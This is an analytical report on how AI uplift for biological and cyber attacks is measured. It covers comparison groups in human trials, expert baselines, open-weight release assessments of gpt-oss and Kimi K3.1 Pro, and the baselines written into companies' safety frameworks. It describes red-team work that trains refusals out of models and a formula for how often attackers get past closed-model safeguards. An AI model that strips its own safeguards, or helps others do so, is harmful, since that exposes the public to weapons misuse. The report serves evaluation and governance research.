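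The two studies therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. Mid-2025 models greatly helped novices with computer-based problems and may have helped them modestly with laboratory work. An attacker would need to do both kinds of work, plus the steps the laboratory trial left out, so neither result estimates an attacker's overall uplift. But a developer who wants to show that AI adds little risk can cite the laboratory trial, and a critic can cite the computer-based study, without misreporting any numbers. Developers have since released much stronger models, so both results probably understate the uplift from today's models.

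Both studies also measure what AI as a whole adds, rather than the marginal risk of a particular release. Participants could combine models from several companies, and in both studies the researchers added new models partway through. That is a sensible way to imitate a real attacker, who has no reason to use only one company's models.

### When the comparison group uses AI anyway

Contamination occurs when members of a comparison group use something they are supposed to do without, which makes the uplift look smaller. In the earlier example, novices succeed 2% of the time without AI and 10% of the time with the new model. If a quarter of the comparison group secretly used the model and got its full benefit, that group's success rate would rise to 4%, and the ratio would fall from 5 to 2.5. A developer that supervised its comparison group loosely would therefore tend to report less uplift,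 and readers could not tell from the scores alone that contamination had lowered it.

Hong and colleagues tried to keep the comparison group from using AI by blocking AI websites and the AI summaries in search results, supplying the laptops and putting the two groups in separate spaces. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the comparison group said afterwards that they had occasionally used AI tools to study. Excluding those four did not change any conclusion, but the true number may be higher, since participants had to admit to breaking the rules. Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust. They told the comparison group to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries, and logged all use of the study's own AI platform, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out AI use elsewhere.

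Strict enforcement does not solve the problem of participants being used to having AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) assumes that most such studies will recruit college students who already know AI systems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites interviews in which 16 practitioners described similar difficulties, including shifting user baselines and large differences in how well people use AI.

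Habitual AI users may search less skilfully without it than people did in 2021, or give up sooner out of annoyance. Either would lower the comparison group's scores and exaggerate the uplift. Competitive participants might instead try harder, which would reduce the measured uplift. In the laboratory trial, the two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so there is little sign that the comparison group was discouraged, although its members became more convinced over the eight weeks that AI would have helped them.

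An internet-only group in 2026 does not quite recreate a world without AI, because the participants have changed and some web pages now contain text produced with AI, which no firewall can fully remove. The group is still a useful approximation of the no-AI baseline, as long as readers understand that researchers had to create it by taking away tools that nearly everyone has.

Anthropic gave a different reason for using an internet-only comparison group. In a 2025 explanation of its trials, it argued that testers should compare AI with "the most easily accessible alternative", which it took to be the internet. The principle is reasonable, but for many people in 2025 the most easily accessible alternative to Claude was another chatbot, so the principle no longer supports an internet-only group.

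A trial whose comparison group uses last year's models measures only what the new release adds. The virology trial of Mythos Preview came close to this. According to *RSP Evaluations*, participants with the new model averaged 4.3 critical failures, about a third fewer than the 6.6 averaged by those with Claude Opus 4.6. Readers still need the result for a group with neither model to see how far Opus 4.6 had already raised the danger.

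A trial could include all three groups: no AI, the best existing models, and the new model. The comparison between the two groups with AI would need the most participants. The developer would also have to decide whether "existing models" means its own last release or the best model anyone can get.

### Tests scored against experts or an earlier model

Trials can take months, so developers do much of their biology testing without a comparison group. They give the model a set of questions and compare its score with that of people or an earlier model.

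The best-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It asks about troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures. In its hardest form, an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Experts averaged 22.1%. Anthropic used that figure as its threshold when it tested Claude Opus 4, then treated the test as saturated because the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already passed. *RSP Evaluations* gives Mythos Preview's score as 57.4%.

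In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices averaged about 5% on this test without AI and 28% with it. A model that scored 15% would do three times as well as an unaided novice and still fall below the expert threshold. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices could take up to an hour and a half. This difference in time may partly explain the study's finding that novices with AI beat the experts. Giving the experts more time, or counting only the best of them, would probably raise the threshold.

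Even among specialists, the standard for comparison can vary a good deal. *RSP Evaluations* reports that Mythos Preview's average on one test of biological design was above the 75th percentile of top American specialists in machine learning and biology, but did not quite match the leading experts. A company could call this result a pass or a fail depending on which specialists it had named in advance.

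How an assessor combines the scores can matter as much as the choice of expert, as tests in the Opus 4 system card show. For 33 questions about biological weapons, Anthropic had answers from novices, people with relevant degrees and experts with doctorates. It set the threshold at matching or beating the experts on more than 80% of the questions. Opus 4 did better than the experts on 17, just over half, which Anthropic considered well below the level of concern. The same answers would have crossed the threshold if the rule had been to beat the experts on most of the questions. On four tasks from a test called LAB-Bench, the model had to reach the human level on all of them to cross the threshold. It reached that level on three but fell short on interpreting figures.

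Anthropic had no measured human baseline for another set of questions, on creative biology, though SecureBio's researchers expected experts to score around 10%. Sonnet 3.7 had scored 41%. Anthropic decided that a similar result from Opus 4 would be weak evidence against a large advance, and Opus 4 scored 45%. Both scores look alarming next to the one expected of experts, but they differ by only four percentage points. Anthropic warned that comparing a new model with an earlier one in this way can have a "frog-boiling effect", and declined to treat the test as strong evidence that Opus 4 was below the next threshold.

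The word "uplift" can also obscure a comparison with an earlier model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that OpenAI rarely uses the term, and has used it for changes in performance between versions of a model. Elsewhere, it usually means the help a model gives people. A reader who confused the two meanings could conclude that a model gives attackers little help when it is merely not much better than its predecessor.

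Expert baselines are also becoming less informative. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice biology tests and clearly exceeded the expert baselines, though most models had been below those baselines in early 2023. Yet Hong and colleagues chose models for their strong scores on such tests and found little measurable benefit in the laboratory. The tests measure only the model, while uplift also depends on what users can get out of it and then carry out. Comparing models with experts can therefore overstate the practical danger, while comparing them with earlier models is more likely to understate it.

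Readers need to know how a human baseline was collected to judge it, but benchmark reports often leave this out. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 reported a human baseline, but only one stated a time limit. The audit was about vision, not biology, but a missing time limit is just as serious for a virology test. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, developers should report the number of participants, how they were recruited, their qualifications and the resources they could use. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from the spring of 2025 with the standard and found noticeable gaps. The developers could easily fill some of these by copying each other's better practices.

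### Proposals for standard criteria

Several researchers have tried to standardise study design as well as reporting. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every uplift study have at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools, AI alone, and people with AI. Including AI alone is an improvement because, without that condition, Zhang and colleagues could not have discovered that many novices would have done better by copying the model's answers.

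Vaccaro and colleagues' main measure is the harmful capability uplift ratio, the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. When nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a sign that AI has made a new capability possible and that the highest level of scrutiny is needed. That conclusion would be hasty in a small trial. If none of ten people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, so a single success in the group with AI might be luck. When the comparison group performs well, its high score limits how large the ratio can get, as in the Opus 4 trial.

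The threshold exceedance framework of Gupta and colleagues uses differences instead of ratios. It counts a gain if it is statistically significant and covers at least 10% of the measure's range. Differences and ratios can rank the same results in opposite orders. With AI, the novices studied by Zhang and colleagues improved from 10% to 41% on a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, and from 5% to 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test. The first gain is larger in percentage points, but the second is larger as a ratio, at more than five compared with about four. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a ratio of five as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about, and by that standard only the gain on the Virology Capabilities Test would count. Both gains exceed the 10% minimum set by Gupta and colleagues.

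The proposals also differ on which kind of error is worse. Vaccaro and colleagues think it worse to miss a dangerous model than to raise a false alarm. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect of concern, and lenient corrections when researchers test many outcomes at once. Gupta and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, a strict method that Vaccaro and colleagues warn can hide real risks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the significance level for new causal claims at 0.005, a tenth of the usual 0.05. That threshold makes sense for a scientific literature full of results that do not replicate, but in a safety test it would make a finding of no significant uplift easier to obtain, unless the trial were also much larger.

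Vaccaro and colleagues suggest reducing the number of human trials by predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running a trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift is high. In the laboratory trial, high benchmark scores did not translate into many more completed tasks, which is a reason for caution. The method might work better for computer-based tasks, but fitting the prediction would first require enough comparable trials, which are scarce. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive a common minimum threshold for biological risk and concluded that there was too little evidence to support a number.

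None of these proposals settles which comparison to use. Vaccaro and colleagues compare people who have AI with people who have search engines and documents, which gives the no-AI baseline. Gupta and colleagues define material uplift as the gain over what people could achieve with other publicly available research or tools. Those tools include free chatbots, but their comparison group got a traditional search engine. *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows developers who have no human baseline to use the scores of earlier models. A developer could follow any of these standards and still strongly influence how much uplift its trial finds by deciding whether the comparison group may use a chatbot.

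## Reference models in open-weight release decisions

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer usually compares the model with other models instead of running a trial with human participants. These reference models take the place of a trial's comparison group because they represent what attackers already have.

### Where the practice comes from

Two documents from 2024 did much to establish this way of judging open models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out six steps for analysing a particular kind of misuse:

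1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this misuse would happen without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk, given the answers so far.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

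The second and third steps describe the baseline. With phishing, for example, email filters can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it, so a model that writes such messages may add less risk than its fluency suggests.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied the steps to seven published studies, each about a different misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Four of them, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, offered no evidence at the fourth step. The reviewers noted that an incomplete study may still be right, but is insufficient to show that open models increase the risk. Such a study can't show that the added risk is small either, so the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof.

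The framework does not always favour open models. The February 2024 paper that introduced it concluded that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had other automated tools and defenders could use the new ones too. It found considerable added risk from sexual images altered without consent, since people can adapt open image models to depict a specific person and run them on a laptop. The conclusion about software flaws assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved, which was easier to believe then than it is now.

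The framework also does not weigh the benefits of openness against the risks, so its creators say it cannot settle a release decision on its own. They included employees of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

An executive order of October 2023 required the US Department of Commerce to report on AI models with open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in July 2024. NTIA considered the risks and benefits that open weights add compared with closed models and other technologies. Because it found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, it favoured their continued release and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act later.

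### OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss

OpenAI used the idea when deciding to release the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests OpenAI ran beforehand. Other developers had mostly reported how often a model refused dangerous requests. Anyone with the weights can train those refusals away, so the OpenAI team asked how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model.

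The team imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Playing this attacker, the team trained the model to stop refusing, and trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release these versions.

The open reference models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The closed one was OpenAI's own o3, which the company had already judged to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

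| Biology test | Adapted gpt-oss against open models | Adapted gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | Comparable to Kimi K2 | One point better |
| Finding errors in protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Within noise of all three | Worse |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Significantly better | Worse |
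| Four tests by SecureBio, on average | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing | Similar |

The adapted gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open models in biology. But OpenAI had not adapted the rivals in the same way, so its tests understated what an attacker could do with them, and the real gap may be smaller. Because this bias works against OpenAI's conclusion, it makes the conclusion more credible. When OpenAI compared the ordinary gpt-oss with the rivals, all without browsing, at least one rival scored at or near its level on most tests.

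The cybersecurity comparison differed in that o3 was the only reference model. No version of gpt-oss beat it. Extra training raised the score on the hardest competition problems by less than the margin of error. None of the models could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. A tie at zero is weak evidence of which model would help an attacker more, and it may not last. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on one test of long attacks at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve parts of it within months, and the open-weight Kimi K3 followed.

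The cybersecurity results show that gpt-oss was no better than a closed model that OpenAI considered well below its threshold. Without an open reference model, they don't measure what gpt-oss added to the tools attackers could already download. The comparison is closer to a judgement about absolute risk, and probably a sound one given how poorly all the models did.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They also warned that the results were noisy and that test scores don't measure other differences between models, such as how easily people can run them.

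### The same results against other baselines

OpenAI's conclusion about biology relied on two comparisons. Gpt-oss was only slightly ahead of the open models, and it was no better overall than o3, which was below the threshold. Changing the baseline can undermine one comparison without affecting the other.

The comparison with open models would not have helped OpenAI against a 2023 baseline, because all three reference models came out later. The adapted gpt-oss beat an approximate expert score of 20% on the long-form questions about biological threats, whereas most models of early 2023 had scored below experts on published biology tests. OpenAI would therefore almost certainly have had to report a substantial increase. It could still have pointed out that gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, but any mistake in its earlier judgement of o3 would then also have affected its judgement of gpt-oss.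 The margin for error was small, since by July 2025 OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

Another possible baseline is the set of models available while the work was under way. SecureBio's tests did not include Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after it had finished its analysis. Removing both from OpenAI's own tests would leave only DeepSeek R1-0528, and the results would change little. DeepSeek's model was already the nearest rival on protocol errors and within noise of gpt-oss on the long-form questions, and gpt-oss was already ahead on troubleshooting. The gap could widen noticeably only on tacit knowledge, where Kimi K2 had matched gpt-oss. OpenAI's conclusion therefore did not depend on the two newer models. Another developer's conclusion might depend on recent releases, because waiting a few weeks for rivals to publish can reduce a model's marginal risk without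 any change to the model.

The choice that matters most is whether the closed reference model has its safeguards on. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 that did not refuse, as an upper estimate of what attackers could get by tricking the public version. Suppose that a closed model and an open one are equally capable, that no other models exist, and that attackers get past the closed model's safeguards in a share q of their attempts. If U is the uplift from unrestricted use of either model, then

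uplift added by publishing the weights = U − qU = (1 − q)U

Using a closed model without refusals as the baseline amounts to setting q to 1, so publishing an equally capable model adds no uplift. If the safeguards always worked, q would be 0 and publication would add the full uplift. On the long-form threat questions, a model that always refuses scores about zero, while the adapted gpt-oss beat the experts.

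The real value of q lies in between. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is intrinsically safer, and recommend examining how well its safeguards work. That would require an estimate of q, which OpenAI did not include in its comparison. Other testers also switch safeguards off. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by two government institutes. According to TechInformed, the closed American models in that test ran without the system-level safeguards that protect their public versions. This is a sensible way to compare what models can do, but it does not show how much an attacker gains when one of them becomes downloadable.

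### What a comparison on release day leaves out

Because OpenAI could do little about misuse after releasing the weights, it put more emphasis than in earlier releases on how much gpt-oss would add to existing technology. This is reasonable, since an attacker who already has an equally good model gains little from another. But because the release can't be undone, a mistaken estimate of what the model adds can also do more harm.

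Two releases with the same marginal risk on the first day can differ greatly in the harm they eventually cause. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company thinks a model has a 90% chance of adding one unit of harm a year and a 10% chance of adding 20, and that it will know which is right by the end of the first year. The expected harm in that year is 2.9 units, whether the company publishes the weights or keeps them and sells access. If it keeps the weights, it can withdraw the model in the bad case, and the expected harm over five years is 6.5 units. If it publishes them, the bad case continues for all five years, and the expected harm is 14.5 units. The difference would be smaller if other free models soon became just as dangerous, or if attackers found ways around the withdrawal.

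Published weights can also become more dangerous as people find better ways to use them. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's strongest training methods, but they acknowledge that more elaborate tools and larger sets of training examples might have produced higher scores. People can apply such improvements to the same weights years later.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI soon gave an example with its own model, Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026 before publishing the weights. In October it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with substantially more post-training (the stage that follows a model's initial training on general data). On the company's test of exploiting software flaws, K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks. K3.1 Pro solved 90.5% before Moonshot took steps to limit its hacking ability. Even an accurate score of 33.3% in July would have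 been a very poor guide to what K3's weights could become within three months. Few criminals could afford that much training, but another company could do it and publish the result.

Each published model also becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well, even though they found the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small.

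### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot did not release the version that scored 90.5%. The version it released solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the released version's training so that the model would not push the limits of what freely available models can do.

| Reference model | Score on Moonshot's test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (81%) compared with it |
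|---|---|---|
| The same model without the cuts | 90.5% | 9.5 points lower |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 4.7 points lower |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% | 47.7 points higher |

Moonshot could accurately describe its new model as less capable of hacking than the uncut version, and a critic could just as accurately call it more than twice as capable as the previous model, K3. The comparison with the uncut version measures how well the cuts worked, but not what the release added, because nobody outside Moonshot ever had that version. The release added a great deal of hacking capability, at least for attackers who would otherwise have used K3.

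The model scored 4.7 points below its open rival, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, but would have scored 4.8 points above it without the cuts. If a release counts as adding risk only when it exceeds what people can already download, the cuts changed the result from added risk to none. In practice, an attacker would probably notice little difference between a model that solves 81% of such tasks and one that solves 86%.

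The test is demanding. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes tasks built on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with protections switched on. The model has three attempts to gain the ability to run any code it chooses. Maier praises Moonshot for publishing results with and without the cuts, which developers rarely do, but calls the effect modest.

Moonshot also said that K3.1 Pro remained behind some closed models that had been public for at least three months. Outside testing broadly supports this. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found K3.1 Pro about equal on three simulated networks to Mythos 5, which had come out in June. But people can use a closed model only through a service that may refuse them, monitor them or close their accounts. A three-month wait gives defenders some time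 to prepare, but it does not mean that attackers have had three months of unrestricted use.

It is uncertain how long the cuts will last. Tse and colleagues consider filtering training data one of the most durable defences for open models, because studies have found that filtered models resist harmful retraining much better than models patched after training. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it while it is running. Filtering can also be too light to matter. OpenAI roughly halved several kinds of biology data in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as a similar one trained without that reduction.

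### Scrutiny that depends on the closed frontier

In a framework for Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and the developer Z.AI, Tse and colleagues make the comparison with closed models a general rule. An open-weight release that exceeds the best closed models should get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that equals them should get standardised tests and shared safety guidance. One well below them needs only lighter measures, such as simplified testing and self-governance by the community. Meta has used a related comparison in its thresholds, asking whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome.

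Such a scale directs effort towards the few releases most likely to give attackers something new, and spares small developers from expensive tests of models that add nothing. But if an American company moves the frontier by releasing a much stronger closed model, an open-weight model that was due for standardised tests could fall into the lightest category without becoming any safer. The scale also suits Z.AI and other open-weight developers whose models trail the best closed ones. AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in offensive cyber tasks. The framework does not give a number for "well below", so a developer would have to decide for itself whether such a gap qualifies.

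Other parts of the framework are stricter. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't control who uses it or how they modify it. They want developers to test for the most capability a well-resourced attacker could extract. They also sort releases into three zones. A green-zone model can be released with standard precautions, a yellow-zone model needs a restricted or staged release, and a red-zone model, which crosses an absolute limit on danger, should not be released. These absolute limits partly make up for the moving frontier. However, they are not fully consistent with the scale, because an open-weight model that only equals the best closed models may be more dangerous than they are.

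The framework leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk more than closed release does. Using closed release as the baseline is also a choice. Open release may add little risk compared with offering the same model behind an interface, but it could add much more compared with having no model at all.

Tse and colleagues base their account of GLM-5.3's staged release on Z.AI's own statement from August 2026. The early stages were useful because Z.AI could still stop if its security partners found something alarming. But once customers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.AI's service, the alternative to publishing the weights was a world that already had the model. A developer could then claim that each stage added little to the one before, much as it could with a series of separate releases. A developer could avoid this by fixing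 the baseline before the first stage and judging the whole sequence against it.

### The case for openness

None of these calculations include the substantial benefits of publishing weights. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. Security teams can do the same with confidential code, and Moonshot argues that open models could help them audit old software that rarely gets a security review. Researchers can study a model's internal workings and repeat experiments after the developer has lost interest in it. Open weights also make it easier to adapt models to languages that large companies neglect.

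Some of the benefits are political, because an open model lets people other than its developer decide what it may do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues add that open models can increase competition among the companies that build on them, and reduce the danger of many services failing together because they all depend on one model. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, give as one reason for openness that independent researchers and regulators need tools for assessing large AI systems. Open weights would let outsiders run tests like OpenAI's on gpt-oss themselves instead of relying on the company's results.

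If a developer measures risk at the margin, it should measure benefits the same way. OpenAI argued that gpt-oss added little dangerous ability because similar open models already existed. Those models could also have done much of the useful work that gpt-oss does, so its marginal benefit was smaller than its total benefit. A company that subtracts the harm existing models could already do, but not the good, will make almost any release look worthwhile.

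Subtracting the baseline reduces some benefits more than others. A fourth open model of similar ability may do little for a hospital that already has three, but it can still increase competition and reduce the number of services affected by a flaw in any one model. Benefits also depend on whether the alternative is a closed release. A hospital that can't send records outside its own network gains from downloadable weights, whereas a programmer who is happy to use the model over the internet gains much less.

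## Baselines written into companies' capability thresholds

OpenAI chose the reference models for gpt-oss when it designed the tests. A company can choose the baseline much earlier by writing it into the capability thresholds of its safety framework. It then has less room to pick a convenient baseline after seeing the results, provided the wording is specific enough to apply. A threshold can also name an ability without comparing it to anything, and companies differ on whether to include a comparison.

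Most of the leading companies revised their frameworks in 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. Meta also replaced an older document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April, according to its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025), according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, but two weeks later it was still applying the existing thresholds to a new model.

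The Frontier Model Forum described Microsoft's and Amazon's baselines before Microsoft's February revision of its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). Microsoft expects the framework to change significantly over time.

| Company and threshold | What the model must do | Stated baseline | Date | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | None in the threshold | None | Anthropic, which aims to have outsiders review its risk reports |
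| Anthropic, novel weapons | Stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists | A world with only the best models of 2023, given as an example | 2023 | As above |
| OpenAI, High in biology and chemistry | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | 2021 | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | Attack well-defended systems without human help | None | None | As above |
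| Google DeepMind, weapons and cyberattacks | Give uplift that causes additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI | None | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Meta | "Substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario | None in the phrase itself | None | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Microsoft (earlier version) | Give marginal capability uplift | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | Time of assessment | Microsoft |
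| Amazon | Give "material" uplift | Other public research or existing tools | None | Amazon |

xAI is harder to place. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) draws on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and xAI considers whether emerging risks meet its "significance and severity thresholds". Those words describe how large a harm is, and leave open how much of it a model has to add.

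### What the phrases commit a company to

OpenAI's biology threshold contains the most specific baseline. It identifies the people (anyone with a basic relevant technical background), the task (creating known biological or chemical threats) and the year (2021). It also assumes "unlimited" access, but a real novice in 2021 would have lacked money, journal subscriptions and specialist software. This assumption raises the baseline and makes the measured uplift smaller. OpenAI repeated the wording in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

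Anthropic's 2023 baseline is looser. A model crosses the company's threshold for novel weapons if a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates could use it to do work that would "otherwise" require recruiting a world-leading specialist. A footnote to "otherwise" gives the world of 2023 as an example, so Anthropic could defend a different comparison without breaking its own policy. The same threshold describes scarce expertise as "currently" the main barrier to such weapons. If other companies' models supplied that expertise, its scarcity would no longer be the main barrier, and a literal reader could conclude that the threshold had lapsed, although the footnote is the best argument against that reading.

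The threshold for known weapons is that the model can "significantly help", and it has no such footnote. Anthropic may have the same year in mind, since its earlier policy used a 2023 baseline for judging a model before safeguards, but this is only a guess and so a poor basis for deciding whether the company has kept its word.

Google DeepMind's baseline is the present world without generative AI, rather than the world at a fixed date. Everything else stays current, including vaccines, search engines and police work. OpenAI's 2021 baseline differs slightly because it includes early language models such as GPT-3, though the difference is probably small for novices attempting a biological attack.

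Meta and OpenAI have both used the phrase "net new", but with different baselines. Under Meta's earlier framework, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an outcome was net new if nobody could have achieved it with existing tools, including other frontier models. OpenAI uses "net new" as one of five tests for which kinds of danger its framework should track, and acknowledges that Meta's framework partly inspired these tests. But OpenAI's baseline excludes other companies' frontier models, which Meta's included. OpenAI compares with existing tools, such as those of 2021, "without access to frontier AI".

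### One model under each wording

In the invented example from earlier, novices succeed at a harmful task 2% of the time with no AI, 3% with the best models of 2023, 9% with today's best free model and 10% with a new model. Suppose novices do no better with the tools of 2021 than with no AI, and a company counts a doubling of the success rate as "meaningful", "significant" or "material".

| Wording | Success rate in the baseline | Does the new model cross the threshold? |
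|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | 2% | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2% | Unsettled, because the extra harm depends on how many people attack |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Unstated | Yes against 2% or 3%, no against 9% |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | 3% | Unsettled, because novices' results say little about replacing a top specialist |
| Microsoft (earlier version) | 9% | Probably not |
| Amazon | 9% if the free model is an "existing tool" | No |
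| Meta, earlier "net new" test | 9% | No |
| Meta, current test | Unstated | Unsettled |

The clearest disagreement is between OpenAI and Amazon. Both would accept every figure in the example, but only OpenAI would have to treat the model as dangerous. Amazon's practice may be stricter than its wording, though. Gupta and colleagues, mostly Amazon employees, gave their comparison group only a search engine. With that design, the baseline in the example would be about 2%, and the new model would easily pass the doubling mark.

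OpenAI's "yes" also involves some judgement. The assistance has to "enable" novices to create a threat, and OpenAI has not published a success rate that would settle whether this assistance does. A 10% chance of success is alarming for weapons that could kill thousands of people, so it would make little sense to say that these novices have not been enabled because nine in ten still fail.

Google DeepMind's wording requires a different calculation, because "additional expected harm" is a difference, not a ratio. If a successful attack kills 5,000 people and ten people attempt one every year, the eight points that the new model adds to the no-AI baseline amount to 4,000 additional expected deaths a year. If one person attempts an attack every hundred years, they amount to four. An uplift trial doesn't measure how often people attempt attacks, so Google has to estimate that and decide what counts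 as severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, notes that the company has not explained where "significant" harm ends and "severe" harm begins, and criticises the framework for not saying who can block a deployment.

Microsoft's result is "probably not" because the company promised only to consider marginal uplift. An assessor could find one point of uplift over the free model and still call the new model high-risk on other grounds.

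A model can fit two tiers of the same framework. In OpenAI's legal framework, the lowest cybersecurity tier includes models whose help is equivalent to publicly available resources. The next tier is for models that give small organisations substantial uplift, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Once somebody publishes the weights of a model that can do this, an equally capable OpenAI model fits both tiers. OpenAI could resolve the overlap by always applying the higher tier.

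### Why a necessity test almost never applies

The older wording of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* set the hardest test to meet. It defined the moderate and high levels by uplift, but reserved the critical level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning one that would not happen without that model.

If two models can each do the job, neither is necessary, however dangerous both are, because an attacker deprived of one can use the other. The substitute doesn't have to be as good. In the invented example, novices with the free model succeed 9% of the time, so an attack can succeed without the new model. Since 2% succeed without any AI, a strict reading of the necessity test would clear the new model even if no other model existed.

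A softer version would ask what share of successful attacks needed the new model. If the model never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked, the share is

(success rate with the model − success rate in the baseline) ÷ success rate with the model

The share of successful attacks that needed the model is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%, when the baseline is the free model, and 8 ÷ 10, or 80%, when the baseline is no AI. The share passes one half exactly when the model more than doubles the success rate, so a company that asks whether an attack "probably" needed its model is asking whether the model more than doubled the success rate, and the answer depends on the baseline.

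A necessity test can only flag the first model that makes something possible, and it stops applying once a second such model appears. This benefits a company whose models trail the frontier. The test also doesn't account for differences in access, because a rival's closed model can count as a substitute even if its safeguards would stop most attackers from using it.

Under the current framework, a model needs safeguards if it would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. This is an improvement because a model can contribute substantially to an attack even when another model could have done the same, just as several mines can each contribute to a miner's illness. But the phrase leaves unclear how to treat a model that is only slightly better than a free one, so a lenient assessor could still count only the model's advantage over the free one.

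Meta has made that harder to do quietly. Before developing a model, it selects a "reference class" of comparable models, its own and other companies', and promises to publish their test results alongside the new model's. Readers would then see how large the comparison was, although Meta still chooses the models in the class.

### Thresholds that state only an ability

Some thresholds avoid the problem by leaving out the comparison. OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended, critical real-world systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

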